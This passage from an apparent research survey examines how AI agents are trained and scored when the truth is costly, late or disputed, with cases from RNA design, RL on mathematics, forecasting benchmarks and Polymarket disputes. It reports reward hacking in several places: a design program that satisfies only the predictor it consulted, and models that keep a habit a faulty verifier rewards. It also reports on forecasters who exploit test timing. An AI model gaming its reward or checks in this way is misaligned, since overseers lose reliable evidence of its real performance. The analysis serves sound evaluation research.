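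These corrections stop working when an agent searches for answers that the cheap judge will accept. The judge's error rate on ordinary answers is then a poor estimate of its error rate on the answers the search finds.

RNA design is one example. RNA is a chain built from four kinds of chemical letter, and it folds as the letters pair with one another. Designers choose a target shape and look for a sequence that folds into it. Only a laboratory experiment can confirm the fold, so the search relies on programs that predict it. *Auditing Discovery Claims* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) used 60 targets in which some pairs cross, which makes the fold hard to predict. Its design program repeatedly adjusted a sequence and ran a predictor on it.

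The program solved 43 of the 60 targets according to the predictor it had consulted. When three predictors had to agree, it solved one.

That drop alone could mean that the three predictors rarely agree. The researchers therefore compared the program's designs for the 43 targets it had apparently solved with a standard solver's designs for the same targets. A predictor that the program had never used confirmed 26 of the solver's designs and only 2 of the program's (p = 8 × 10⁻⁷). When the researchers changed the program to seek agreement between predictors, it solved between 3 and 8 of the 60.

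All three predictors only estimate how a design would fold. They share many assumptions about the energy of a fold, so they may make the same mistakes, and requiring all three to agree may reject designs that would work. The study therefore doesn't establish how many of the 43 would fold correctly in a laboratory, but it shows that a score of 43 from the first predictor is very weak evidence of success.

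The damage also depends on how the agent searches. Six language models wrote their own design programs, and the researchers studied in depth the two whose programs ran without timing out. On targets that these programs and the original one had all apparently solved, the outside predictor confirmed 29.3% of the new programs' designs and 9.5% of the original's. The new programs also called predictors less often.

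A few laboratory tests can show that a predictor is this misleading. If only 2 of the 43 designs folded correctly, and a lab tested five at random, there would be a 99% chance that at least four would fail. Ranking two good agents may take thousands of true labels.

### How much truth training needs

A developer can also train mostly on a reward that is easy to obtain and use the truth only some of the time. The main experiments on this use mathematics, where the truth is easy enough to obtain that researchers can measure what they lose by using it less often.

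Egashira and colleagues alternated between a faulty verifier and a perfect one while training models to do arithmetic. When the fault had made learning stall, using the perfect verifier on one step in ten was mostly enough to fix the problem, though the models learned more slowly than with perfect rewards throughout. When the fault rewarded a certain programming word, using it on one step in ten only slowed the collapse, and preventing the collapse took every second step. In a run of 128,000 attempts, one step in ten requires about 13,000 true checks, and every second step requires 64,000.

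In most cases the models kept the rewarded habit but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then gave every attempt the same reward, so all the useful learning came from the steps with true checks.

#### Choosing which problems to label

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, instead limited true answers to 20% of the training problems. For the rest, they rewarded the model for matching the answer that most of its own attempts agreed on, a self-generated reward that is prone to collapse. The table gives average scores on six sets of mathematics problems.

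| Qwen3 model | No true labels | 20%, chosen at random | 20%, chosen by Wang and colleagues' method | All true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 23.18 | 22.86 | 25.67 | 26.69 |
| 4 billion parameters | 32.03 | 32.15 | 37.07 | 41.14 |
| 8 billion parameters | 36.52 | 35.46 | 43.59 | 44.59 |

Labeling a random 20% of problems worked no better than labeling none, because the model still learned from wrong majority answers on the other 80%. When Moya and colleagues audited a faulty verifier, checking a random quarter of cases was enough, but all the errors in that case came from one habit.

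Some labels are more useful than others. Suppose three of four attempts answer 7 and one answers 5. If the truth is 5, rewarding the majority answer pushes the model in exactly the wrong direction, and a true label reverses the push. If the truth is 9, all four attempts are wrong, so a true label gives them equal rewards and cancels the push. Wang and colleagues measure a label's value as the distance between the advantages under the majority answer and those under the true answer. That distance is twice as large when the truth is 5 as when it is 9.

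Nobody can compute that distance before buying the label, so the method uses two small classifiers. One predicts whether a problem's majority answer is reliable, and the problems with the highest predicted reliability keep that answer as their reward. The other predicts which of the remaining problems have the most valuable labels. The method buys those labels and drops the rest from training.

Dropping problems from training seems to account for much of the improvement. In one test, the researchers chose labels using the real distances, which a developer wouldn't know, but kept the majority reward on every other problem. The largest model scored only 39.51, compared with 43.59 for the practical method. Random labelling also did better when they trained only on the labelled problems. A developer with a small budget should therefore consider leaving out doubtful problems before trying a clever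 way to choose labels.

#### Checking only the majority answer

Automatic proof can replace all human labels when a problem has a formal statement. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) had a model make eight attempts at each problem and used the proof checker Lean on only the most common answer, so a batch of 128 problems needed 128 proof checks for its 1,024 attempts. If the system proved the answer, every attempt that gave it earned the reward. If not, the attempts that gave it received a small penalty, and the remaining attempts received rewards or penalties according to how many of them gave the same answer.

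On Qwen3-1.7B, this method averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for training on the true answers and 32.64 for majority voting. On a Llama model, it scored 31.85 against 31.53 for training on the true answers, and on a larger Qwen model both scored 43.90. These results are impressive given that only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were right (see the section on verifiers).

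The main method may not match training on the true answers as closely as it appears to. Chen, Fu and colleagues also tried a version that rewarded the majority answer when the proof failed. By their own formula, this version gives every attempt the same reward as ordinary majority voting, because the majority answer is rewarded whether or not the proof succeeds. Yet it averaged 28.26 on Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 32.64 for ordinary majority voting, and the gap was more than seven points on the larger Qwen model. Unless the two versions differed in some other way, training runs with identical rewards can end several points apart. Majority voting is unusually unstable, so the main method probably varies less, but repeated runs would be needed to tell whether it matches training on the true answers.

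The choice of reward when the proof fails also matters. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 33.48 when every attempt got zero reward in that case, almost two points below the full method, because the model then learns nothing from the problem. It averaged 30.14 when an attempt was rewarded at random.

Even a poor outside check can be useful if the developer doesn't rely on it too heavily. Gupta and Joshi describe work by Liao and colleagues in which only 25% to 39% of the answers that a tool-based verifier accepted were right. Giving the accepted answers extra weight in the majority vote still improved on plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but discarding every rejected answer made the results worse.

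## When the truth arrives late

Some answers cost almost nothing to check but take years to arrive. If an agent forecasts today what will happen by 2036, anyone can look up the answer in 2036, but spending more money won't make it available sooner.

An agent that waits for its scores learns slowly, and it may have changed or gone out of use by the time they arrive. OpenAI's GPT-5 first took part in ForecastBench on 31 August 2025, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger in *How well can large language models predict the future?* The benchmark's longest questions run for ten years, so a ten-year forecast from that round would get its score in 2035, when few people will be deciding whether to use GPT-5. In training, a late reward may be for a forecast the model would no longer make.

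The answers that arrive early can also be a biased sample, so scoring forecasters on those answers may rank them in the wrong order even when every answer is correct.

### Why early answers mislead

Suppose two forecasters answer 100 questions, each about whether some event will happen between January and the end of December. One gives every event a probability of 0.9, and the other gives every event 0.3. Thirty of the events will happen, spread evenly over the year. By the end of June, 15 questions have resolved, all Yes, because none can resolve No until the year is over.

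| Questions scored | Brier score for always 0.9 | Brier score for always 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| The 15 resolved by the end of June | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| All 100 at the end of the year | 0.57 | 0.21 |

The worse forecaster leads until December 31, when 70 questions resolve No at once. Asking more questions wouldn't help, since even 10,000 would give the same scores in June. A model trained on the answers available in June would learn to forecast a probability of 1 every time, because all of those answers are Yes.

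Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 random events and a perfect forecaster who knew the true probability of each. At every date before the last question closed, the perfect forecasts looked too low. The effect was smaller in real data from Metaculus. Of 2,018 questions with known answers in August 2024, 35 had closing dates still in the future. These 35 could resolve early only if the event happened, so including them had to raise the frequency of Yes outcomes. For a given forecast, the frequency rose by 1.47 percentage points, a large shift for 1.7% of the sample. Metaculus corrects for the bias in its public track record.

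The remedy is to leave out every question that hasn't reached its closing date, even if its answer is already known. In the example, that means scoring nothing in June. The wait can be much longer. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published earthquake probabilities for California over the next 30 years. In 2019 a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck an area where the survey had put the chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7 at under 10%. Lehmann points out that nobody can fairly score the whole set of forecasts until 2038, even though this one looks like a mistake.

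Asking about several dates shortens the wait. Suppose the two forecasters had also given a probability that each event would happen by the end of June, and that both expected events to be spread evenly through the year. They would have said 0.45 and 0.15. At the end of June, all 100 of these shorter questions have answers, 15 Yes and 85 No. The scores are 0.22 and 0.13, so the better forecaster is now ahead.

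### How ForecastBench handles open questions

ForecastBench's dataset questions (Karger et al.) ask for forecasts of the same series at eight horizons, from 7 days to 10 years. Each question refers to a fixed date, so Yes and No answers become known at the same time.

Short-horizon forecasts still resolve first. New systems appear on a preliminary leaderboard once 225 of their dataset questions have resolved, which the Forecasting Research Institute says usually takes about ten days. Only the seven-day forecasts can have come due by then. Systems join the main leaderboard after 50 days, which is still too soon for the 90-day forecasts. This was part of Good Judgment's complaint in the dispute over parity. Fifty days is a compromise even for measuring short-run skill. Dominus reports that, on market questions, only about 70% of the systems in the top quarter at that point stay there.

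Market questions are harder because many ask whether something will happen by a certain date. Two years after the superforecasters answered 90 of them, 33 were still open. If some of the other 57 resolved early, early-resolution bias could affect the superforecasters' measured lead over the market. Subtracting the market's score doesn't remove this bias, because a forecaster who gave a higher probability than the market scores better than the market on every question that resolves Yes early.

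Karger and colleagues originally scored open market questions against the previous day's crowd forecast. In the example, 15 of the 85 questions still open in June will resolve Yes, so a well-informed crowd would give each a probability of about 0.18. If we score the open questions against that figure and the resolved ones against their answers, the forecaster who always says 0.9 gets 0.45 and the other gets 0.09. Both scores are 0.12 better than they will be in December, so the gap between the forecasters is already correct.

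Scoring open questions against the crowd's forecast is only as reliable as that forecast. An agent that copies the crowd gets a nearly perfect score, while an agent that forecasts better than the crowd loses points until the outcome is known.

### What delay costs a learner

Learning theorists measure how much delay hurts learning in terms of regret, which is the reward the best fixed strategy in hindsight would have earned minus the reward the learner earned. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) shows that the harm depends on whether the world is stable.

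In the worst case, outcomes can follow any pattern, including one that an adversary chose. For this case, they run several copies of an ordinary learning algorithm. A copy that has made a forecast waits for its answer before it makes another, and if every copy is waiting, the program creates a new one. A constant delay of τ rounds requires τ + 1 copies, each of which handles an equal share of the n rounds. If the ordinary algorithm's regret after n rounds is at most f(n), the regret with delay is at most

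(τ + 1) × f(n/(τ + 1)).

Typically f(n) grows like the square root of n, in which case a delay of τ rounds multiplies the bound by √(τ + 1). For example, a delay of 99 rounds makes the bound ten times as large.

When the outcomes are independent draws from a distribution that never changes, delay adds to the regret instead of multiplying it. For a learner choosing among a fixed set of options,

regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + Σ ΔᵢGᵢ.

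Here Δᵢ is how much worse option i is on average than the best option, and Gᵢ is the expected maximum number of answers about option i that are outstanding at once. With two options that differ by 0.1 and a delay of 99 rounds, the extra regret is at most 9.9, however long the learner continues. The delay adds regret only once because, in a stable world, an old answer is as informative as a new one.

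Real forecasting falls between these cases, since only some patterns in politics or markets last for decades. No algorithm can substantially reduce the worst-case penalty when each outcome reveals how every possible forecast would have scored, as it does for a probability forecast.

The more encouraging result also assumes that the length of the delay is independent of the outcome. Late answers then arrive out of order but are otherwise a fair sample. Questions with a deadline break this assumption, because a Yes can arrive at any time but a No can arrive only at the end. A learner can restore the independence by not using any answer until the closing date, but it then has to wait longer.

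### Testing on events that have already happened

The usual way to avoid waiting is a backtest, in which a model forecasts past events as if they had not yet happened. *Future-as-Label* used past events for both training and testing. A backtest assumes that the model has no information from after the simulated forecast date, but such information can leak in several ways.

The choice of questions can give away the answers. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), Paleka, Goel and colleagues imagine a developer in 2025 testing a model on a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the only answer anyone could have known by 2025 was No. This is early-resolution bias again, but here a forecaster that knows the date of the test can exploit it. In the dataset that Halawi and colleagues used, at least 3.8% of questions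 had resolved early in this way, and in another dataset at least 10% were trivial to answer for the same reason. The remedy is again to use only questions whose answers would be known by the test date whichever way they turned out.

Web search is another source of leaks. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese group of atomic bomb survivors, and allowed only pages from before October 2024. One result, dated January, mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize that the group won that October. Removing such pages may not be enough, because today's search engine selects which old pages to show. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently returned the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic.

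The model's training data may also include the outcome. GPT-4o has an official knowledge cutoff of October 2023 and normally answers that it has no information about later events. When told that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date for a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that month. This may have been a guess, since newspapers in October were already discussing a meeting. Paleka and colleagues argue that the published tests can't rule out inflated results from leaks, but they don't claim to have shown that any published result was inflated. *AI forecasting in 2026* is also wary of backtests as evidence that language models match superforecasters.

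Training on past events can also leak answers to questions about earlier ones. A model that has learned who won an election can infer who won the primaries. Training on events in date order prevents this, but the model has then always been trained on what happened just before each question, so it practices only short-range forecasting.

#### Measuring the leak

Developers often check for memorised outcomes by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. If it does much better on the earlier events, they suspect leakage. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tried a similar comparison on five leading models, using only ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the answers could have been in the training data. Four of the five models still did significantly better on the earlier half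 of the questions, where their advantage over the crowd in Brier score was up to 0.061 larger. A model legitimately knows more about the period near its cutoff, and this produces the same pattern of scores as leakage.

Scores alone provably can't separate a model's forecasting skill from its memory of the outcomes. If a model's average Brier score is 0.15 on questions resolved before its training cutoff, its score without having seen the outcomes could have been anything from 0.15 to 1, and adding more questions won't narrow that range.

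Even a faint memory of the outcome can distort a model's score considerably. Suppose a model would give a probability of 0.6 to an event that happened, but leaked information moves its forecast halfway to the truth, to 0.8. Its Brier score falls from 0.16 to 0.04, a 75% reduction. In general, moving the forecast a fraction w of the way to the outcome reduces the Brier score by a fraction w(2 − w).

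A developer can measure leakage against the cutoff or against a second model that can't have seen any of the answers. Without leakage, error should rise gradually around the cutoff, so a sudden jump suggests that memorised answers have stopped helping. With a second model, the developer compares how much each model's Brier score worsens from the earlier questions to the later ones. If the tested model's score worsens by 0.05 and the second model's by 0.03, the estimated leakage is 0.02. This assumes that both scores would worsen by the same amount without leakage.

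The methods detected leakage that Zhang and Stadie had planted in test models and found none in a clean model. Among leading models, they found one clear sign of leakage at a cutoff. In five other cases that the usual check would have flagged, they found no significant leakage at the cutoffs tested, though they can miss small effects.

*All Leaks Count, Some Count More (2026)* splits a model's written reasoning into separate claims and traces when each became knowable. Its program, TimeSPEC, bases the forecast only on claims that pass this check. This should work well against leaks that appear in the reasoning, but it is less clear how it would catch a remembered outcome that influences how the model weighs legitimate claims.

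### Using an early outcome in place of a late one

Medical researchers sometimes measure a drug's effect on blood pressure because its effect on deaths would take years to appear. Blood pressure is then a surrogate, an early outcome that stands in for a later one. In 2019 the economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed combining several surrogates into a "surrogate index":

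1. In older data that contain both early and late outcomes, fit a model that predicts the late outcome from the early ones.
2. In a new experiment, use the early outcomes to predict the late outcome for each person.
3. Compare the average prediction for people who received the treatment with the average for people who didn't.

Suppose older records show that 60% of people with a job after 18 months are also employed years later, compared with 20% of people without a job at that point. A new training programme raises employment after 18 months from 40% to 50%. The index predicts later employment of 40% with the programme and 36% without it, an effect of four percentage points.

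The method assumes that the treatment affects the late outcome only through the surrogates. If the programme mostly places people in temporary jobs, the four points may never appear. It also assumes that the relation between the surrogates and the outcome in the older data still holds. Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training experiment in California, where they could compare its predictions with what happened. Data from the first year and a half would have been enough to estimate the effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than if they had waited for the full data. The result is good evidence for that programme, but another treatment might work through channels that early employment doesn't capture.

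For open questions, ForecastBench also uses a surrogate, the crowd forecast. For long-range forecasts about AI, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis (2026)* recommends holding tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away and looking for the milestones that predict later developments. But nobody can fit step 1 for a kind of event that has never happened, such as the arrival of AI that matches people at most tasks.

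Training an agent on a surrogate is riskier than using a surrogate to evaluate a fixed treatment, because the agent may learn to raise only the early outcome, much as the RNA design program satisfied only its own predictor.

### Rewarding people for predicting other forecasters

Some questions have no usable surrogate and no outcome that anyone could score. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to collect a reward for forecasting it. A forecaster who cares only about the reward should therefore put the chance of extinction at zero.

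In 2021 Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock proposed reciprocal scoring for questions whose answers arrive late. The organiser divides skilled forecasters into two groups that don't communicate and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast. The organiser can score these predictions immediately. If the forecasters expect the other group to work hard and get close to the truth, their best prediction of its median is their own best estimate of the truth.

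That expectation is the weak point. Suppose a forecaster has evidence that a risk is 10% but expects the other group, which lacks the evidence, to say 3%. She scores best by reporting 3%, so her forecast leaves out what she knows. The groups could also make the same mistake and both score well. Both problems are common in peer prediction, the family of methods that includes reciprocal scoring. They would be worse with two groups of AI agents built on the same model, because the groups could predict each other well without knowing anything about the world.

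Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested the method on questions whose outcomes could be checked. Forecasters rewarded for predicting the other group's forecasts were about as accurate as those rewarded with a proper scoring rule. This shows that the method can motivate people to forecast carefully, but it can't show that skilled groups converge on the truth about the year 2100, for which they have much less evidence.

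### Whether short-run accuracy carries over

The remaining option is to trust long-range forecasts from people or agents with good short-range records. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposed tournaments that would keep forecasters accountable for short-term accuracy while trying new methods on long-term questions. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022, asked 169 superforecasters and experts 172 questions. The two groups disagreed widely about the long run. The median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median expert gave 6%.

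By mid-2025, 38 of the short-range questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, so the results don't favour either group's view of extinction. Among individuals, the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

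These correlations compare short-run accuracy with long-run opinions, because nobody yet has a long-run record. They show that the most accurate participants didn't share a distinctive view of the risks, but they can't show whether those participants will also be the most accurate in the long run. Thirty-eight questions also give a noisy measure of one person's skill, and noise pushes correlations towards zero.

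The groups differ more clearly on the AI questions. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened on three AI benchmarks and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and experts gave 24.6%. Both groups underestimated progress, superforecasters by more. The Olympiad result is subject to early-resolution bias. The question asked in which year an AI would win gold, and it had an answer by mid-2025 only because an AI won that July. If none had, the question would still be open, and forecasters who expected a later date would have received no credit. Without the Olympiad question, the averages are 12% and 30%, so the experts' lead doesn't depend on it.

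This doesn't make the experts better forecasters of technology in general. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

Individual forecasters also didn't beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median didn't beat the trend rule either. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. An agent could therefore build a good three-year record by assuming that little will change, and nobody could tell from that record whether it can foresee a large change.

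Forecast accuracy seems to fall over longer periods. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon (2018)* cites a review by Fye and colleagues in which 38% to 39% of technology forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer-range forecasts. But we can't tell from those figures whether the people who were best at the shorter forecasts were also best at the longer ones.

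The tournament's next set of questions resolves in 2030 and will allow a more direct test, because researchers can compare the same people's accuracy over three years and over eight. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

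## When people disagree about what the truth is

The tournament's question about Nick Bostrom is what he will have said, presumably because people in 2030 may still disagree about whether artificial general intelligence exists. Waiting longer or paying for more checks would not settle that disagreement.

In a dispute about facts, people disagree about what happened, as with the suspected tampering in Paris, and better evidence could settle it. In a dispute about meaning, they agree on what happened but not on whether the question's words cover it, and clearer rules might have prevented the argument. In a dispute about values or judgement, such as whether a joke is offensive, people can agree on the facts and the words and still give different answers. There may then be no single right answer, so a resolver's fidelity is undefined until the developer decides whose judgement counts.

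### Forecasting the ruling

Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening. The resolver records real events as Yes 80% of the time and non-events as Yes 2% of the time. The probability of a Yes on the record is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.722.

The Brier score depends on the record, so the best-scoring report is 0.72, with an expected score of 0.201, compared with 0.232 for a report of 0.9. The scoring rule is still strictly proper, but it now rewards the agent for predicting the ruling. A forecaster who knows only that 72% of similar questions end in Yes would beat one who knows the event's exact probability and reports it.

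If the resolver's error rates are known and the same for every question, a reader can undo the distortion. Subtracting 0.02 from the report and dividing by 0.78 (J in the section on verifiers) recovers 0.9. But in real disputes, the chance of a Yes depends on the question's wording and on who decides, so an agent can improve its score by studying the people who rule.

### How UMA settles a dispute

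Most Polymarket questions outside the short-term price contracts go through UMA, a blockchain system whose token holders vote on contested answers. According to Polymarket's documentation, the process works as follows:

1. After the event, someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750.
2. For two hours, anyone can challenge the proposal by posting a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the proposal stands and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward.
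3. A challenge leads to a second proposal. If someone challenges that one too, the question goes to a vote.
4. People argue the case on UMA's Discord server for 24 to 48 hours.
5. UMA's token holders vote over about 48 hours.

A disputed question takes four to six days in total to resolve. According to the documentation, anyone can propose an outcome, but since September 2025 Polymarket has been able to limit proposals on chosen markets to accounts with a good record. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that disputes fell by 68% in the first month.

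Each vote is weighted by the tokens the voter has staked, or locked up as a deposit. On the first day voters submit a hash of their vote, much as agents do in Foresight Arena, and on the second day they reveal the vote itself. An answer wins if holders of at least 65% of all staked tokens agree on it. Otherwise the question moves to another round.

Under the formula in UMA's *DVM 2.0*, anyone who votes for a losing answer or doesn't vote loses 0.1% of their stake, and the winning voters split what they lose in proportion to their own stakes. If holders of 80% of the tokens vote Yes, holders of 15% vote No and holders of 5% don't vote, each Yes voter gains 0.025% of their stake.

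This formula does not depend on what happened. UMA's *FAQs* define the correct answer as the one that reaches the threshold, and acknowledge that voters are "incentivized to vote with the majority". The design relies on a Schelling point, an answer that people choose independently because they expect others to choose it. If the question is who won a football match, the truth is the obvious choice. On an ambiguous question, a voter who believes the right answer is No but expects most others to vote Yes does better by voting Yes. Token holders, like the forecaster, are then trying to predict a ruling.

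### A permanent peace with Iran

In June 2026, Polymarket had to decide whether the United States and Iran had agreed to a "permanent peace deal" by 15 June. The rules, quoted in The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026), required an agreement to state that hostilities had ended or would "permanently cease", or to otherwise clearly signal a lasting end to them. Explicitly temporary agreements didn't count.

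The two governments' memorandum fitted both descriptions. It declared an "immediate and permanent end" to military operations, but also committed the two sides to negotiate a final agreement within 60 days. The date was also in dispute. Ynetnews' *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket’s Iran deal ruling* explains that the 15 June contract required an official signing, or announcements by both governments that they had signed. President Trump wrote on 14 June that the deal was "now complete", and Iran's Supreme National Security Council confirmed that the two sides had finalised it, but the formal signing took place on 17 June.

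The final ruling was Yes. This seems defensible on the word "permanent", because the contract depended on the agreement's wording, which included a permanent end. It didn't depend on whether the peace lasted, so the attacks weeks later don't refute that reading. The ruling is harder to defend on the date, because "complete" and "finalised" don't quite mean "signed". The 15 June contract alone had drawn $177 million in trading.

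Omer Aganihu, who lost about $2,300, calculated that seven of the 565 voters held 50.3% of the votes and that all seven voted Yes. He concludes that they decided the result, but they couldn't have done so alone, because a verdict needs 65% of the staked tokens. The Block reported that more than 99% of the voting power was behind Yes while the vote was still open. This near-unanimity is weak evidence that the ruling was right, because the penalty encourages voters to join the side they expect to win.

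Contracts stay open for trading during a dispute, so people can bet on how the voters will rule, as Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets’ Settlement Problem* points out. On 17 June, The Block reported just over $120 million of trading in the 15 June contract. If that figure is comparable with the later $177 million, people traded tens of millions of dollars after the deadline, when the main thing left to predict was the vote.

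### A sale in May, announced in June

Another contract was on whether Strategy (formerly MicroStrategy), a company with a large bitcoin reserve, would sell any bitcoin by 31 May 2026. On 1 June the company disclosed that it had sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May. Two people in turn proposed No as the outcome, others challenged both proposals, and the question went to a vote.

People disagreed about whether the sale had to become public before the deadline, though hardly anyone disputed the sale itself. Polymarket can't overrule UMA's voters, but it can publish clarifications that they are supposed to consider. It told them that nothing had confirmed a sale within the market's timeframe and that later confirmation "does not qualify", and they ruled No.

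The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (2026) gives the price of Yes during the dispute as 12 cents. By then the company had announced the sale and its dates, so the price must have been a forecast of the ruling rather than an estimate of whether the sale took place. An agent that had correctly given a May sale a probability of 0.95 would have had a Brier score of 0.90, almost the worst possible. To score well, it would have had to predict both a filing made the day after the deadline and how Polymarket would read its own rules.

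The clarification may also have swayed voters for reasons that have little to do with its merits. Those who want to be in the majority have to guess how others will vote, and a public statement from the platform is an obvious hint.

### One halftime show, two results

Polymarket and its rival Kalshi both took bets on whether Cardi B would perform in Bad Bunny's halftime show at the Super Bowl in February 2026. She appeared briefly, dancing and mouthing the lyrics without a microphone. According to the law firm Steptoe, Polymarket ruled that she had performed. Kalshi's rules excluded dancing or appearing on stage without singing or playing an instrument, but it wasn't clear whether she had sung. Kalshi froze trading and settled at the last price, paying $0.26 for each Yes contract and $0.74 for each No.

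The dispute on Polymarket was therefore about what "perform" meant. Kalshi had defined the word, so its dispute was about the facts.

An agent that gave her performance a probability of 0.9 would get a Brier score of 0.01 under Polymarket's verdict, but 0.41 if a developer used Kalshi's settlement of 0.26 as the outcome. Kalshi's payments didn't depend on what each trader had paid, although Bloomberg Law's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026) describes them as essentially refunds. Kalshi in effect rewarded people for predicting the market's last price, and somebody who had bought No at 90 cents lost 16 cents.

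### Voters with money on the result

*Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal analysis of UMA's votes, published in May 2026. At least 60% of active voters had direct links to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a direct financial stake in the outcome. The ten largest wallets held more than half the voting power in most disputes. By mid-May, more than 1,150 markets had been disputed in 2026, more than in all of 2025.

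These figures show that conflicts of interest are common, but not how often they changed a result. A dispute counts among the one in five even if only one small voter had a conflict. People who bet on Yes also tend to believe in Yes, so they might vote that way without thinking of profit. The figures could also be too low, because an analysis that links wallets to accounts will miss anyone who keeps the two separate.

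The penalty does little to deter a voter with a large bet. Someone with $200,000 of staked tokens loses $200 by voting with the minority, which is trivial if the vote might help save a $20,000 bet. UMA's main defence is that corruption would destroy the tokens' value. An attacker would need 65% of them and couldn't sell for a week after unstaking, by which time the price would have collapsed. This defence is good against plainly false rulings, such as naming the wrong winner of an election, but much weaker when either answer is arguable, because a self-interested ruling would look like an honest one.

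UMA's *The Power of Blind Consensus* adds that secret voting prevents collusion, because nobody knows how the others are voting until it is too late to adjust. Secrecy stops voters from copying votes already cast, but they can still discuss the case beforehand, and the process includes a public debate.

A voter known as Scout offered a blunter defence after UMA.rocks, a UMA voting group, removed him over allegations of market manipulation. He told the Journal that the choice is between "traders with a conflict of interest" and "morons with no conflict of interest". He has a point, because working out whether a memorandum satisfies a contract takes effort, and people without a stake have little reason to make it. But courts and exchanges pay people to decide cases in which they have no stake. Kalshi settles its own disputes, which removes the anonymous voters but leaves the decision to a company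 with its own interests.

#### Preventing disputes

Steptoe advises platforms to define the key terms, name the authoritative sources and test each contract against awkward cases before trading opens. Anyone who writes forecasting questions for AI agents could do the same. Some newer systems have software settle every contract from a data source chosen beforehand. This removes the voters, but someone still has to decide in advance what the terms cover, such as whether dancing counts as performing.

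Discarding disputed questions after the event can bias the set that remains. Suppose 100 questions ask whether two countries will sign a peace deal. In 75 cases nothing happens, in 10 there is an undisputed deal, and in 15 the outcome is arguable. People mostly argue about whether a deal counts when something resembling a deal has happened, and 10 of the 15 arguable cases are deals in the sense the question's author intended. The true rate is therefore 20%. If the developer drops the arguable cases, 10 of the remaining 85 are deals, so an agent trained on them would learn a rate of about 12%.

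### When the annotators disagree

Sufficiently clear rules could in principle have given all three contracts a right answer, but they could not do the same for much of the data used to train and test language models. Developers ask people, known as annotators, to label whether a comment is sarcastic or a joke is offensive, and often take the majority's answer as the truth, much as UMA does.

Suppose 60% of people find a joke offensive. The majority label is "offensive", which is also the label for a joke that offends everyone. Against this label, a model that outputs 0.6 gets a Brier score of 0.16, while a model that outputs 1 gets a perfect 0. Training on majority labels teaches the model to be certain about questions that divide people.

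Majority labels can also erase a group's view completely. If 30% of annotators come from a group that finds a certain kind of joke offensive and nobody else does, every such joke will be marked harmless in the answer key. With few annotators, the label also depends partly on chance. When 60% of people find a joke offensive, a random panel of three will have a majority for "not offensive" 35% of the time.

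The alternative is to score the model against every annotator's answer. If each answer counts as a separate outcome, then s, the share of people who say "offensive", replaces the true probability in the Brier score, so the best report is s. For the joke above, a report of 0.6 scores 0.24 and a report of 1 scores 0.40. The panel for each joke can be small. A panel of five gives only a rough estimate of s, with a standard error of 22 percentage points, but these errors average out over many jokes.

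Researchers have begun to test whether models can predict disagreement between annotators. The 2025 edition of Learning With Disagreements, a competition for language researchers, used four datasets on sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and whether one sentence follows from another. Systems had to predict either the distribution of annotators' answers or each annotator's answer. In the same year, Jingwei Ni and colleagues reported that language models were poor at predicting disagreement, and that tests against majority labels could hide this. The reasoning that models learn through RLVR made these predictions worse, although it generally improves performance on other tasks. A plausible reason is that a verifier normally accepts only one answer per question, so training with it encourages models to settle on one.

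In a distribution of answers, careless mistakes count as opinions. Leon Weber-Genzel and colleagues addressed this in 2024 by having annotators explain their labels and later judge whether each explanation supported its label. Labels were probably errors if the annotators who gave them no longer defended them, and the disagreement that remained was more likely to be real.

Scoring a model against the distribution of people's answers replaces a dispute about values with the factual question of how many people in some population would give each answer. That question has an outside truth. But the developer still has to choose the population, and a model can learn that 60% of people find a joke offensive without learning whether it should tell the joke.

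### Rewarding honesty without an answer key

So far, this section has assumed that annotators report what they really think. If they are paid for their answers, a developer may want to reward honest answers without having a right answer to compare them with.

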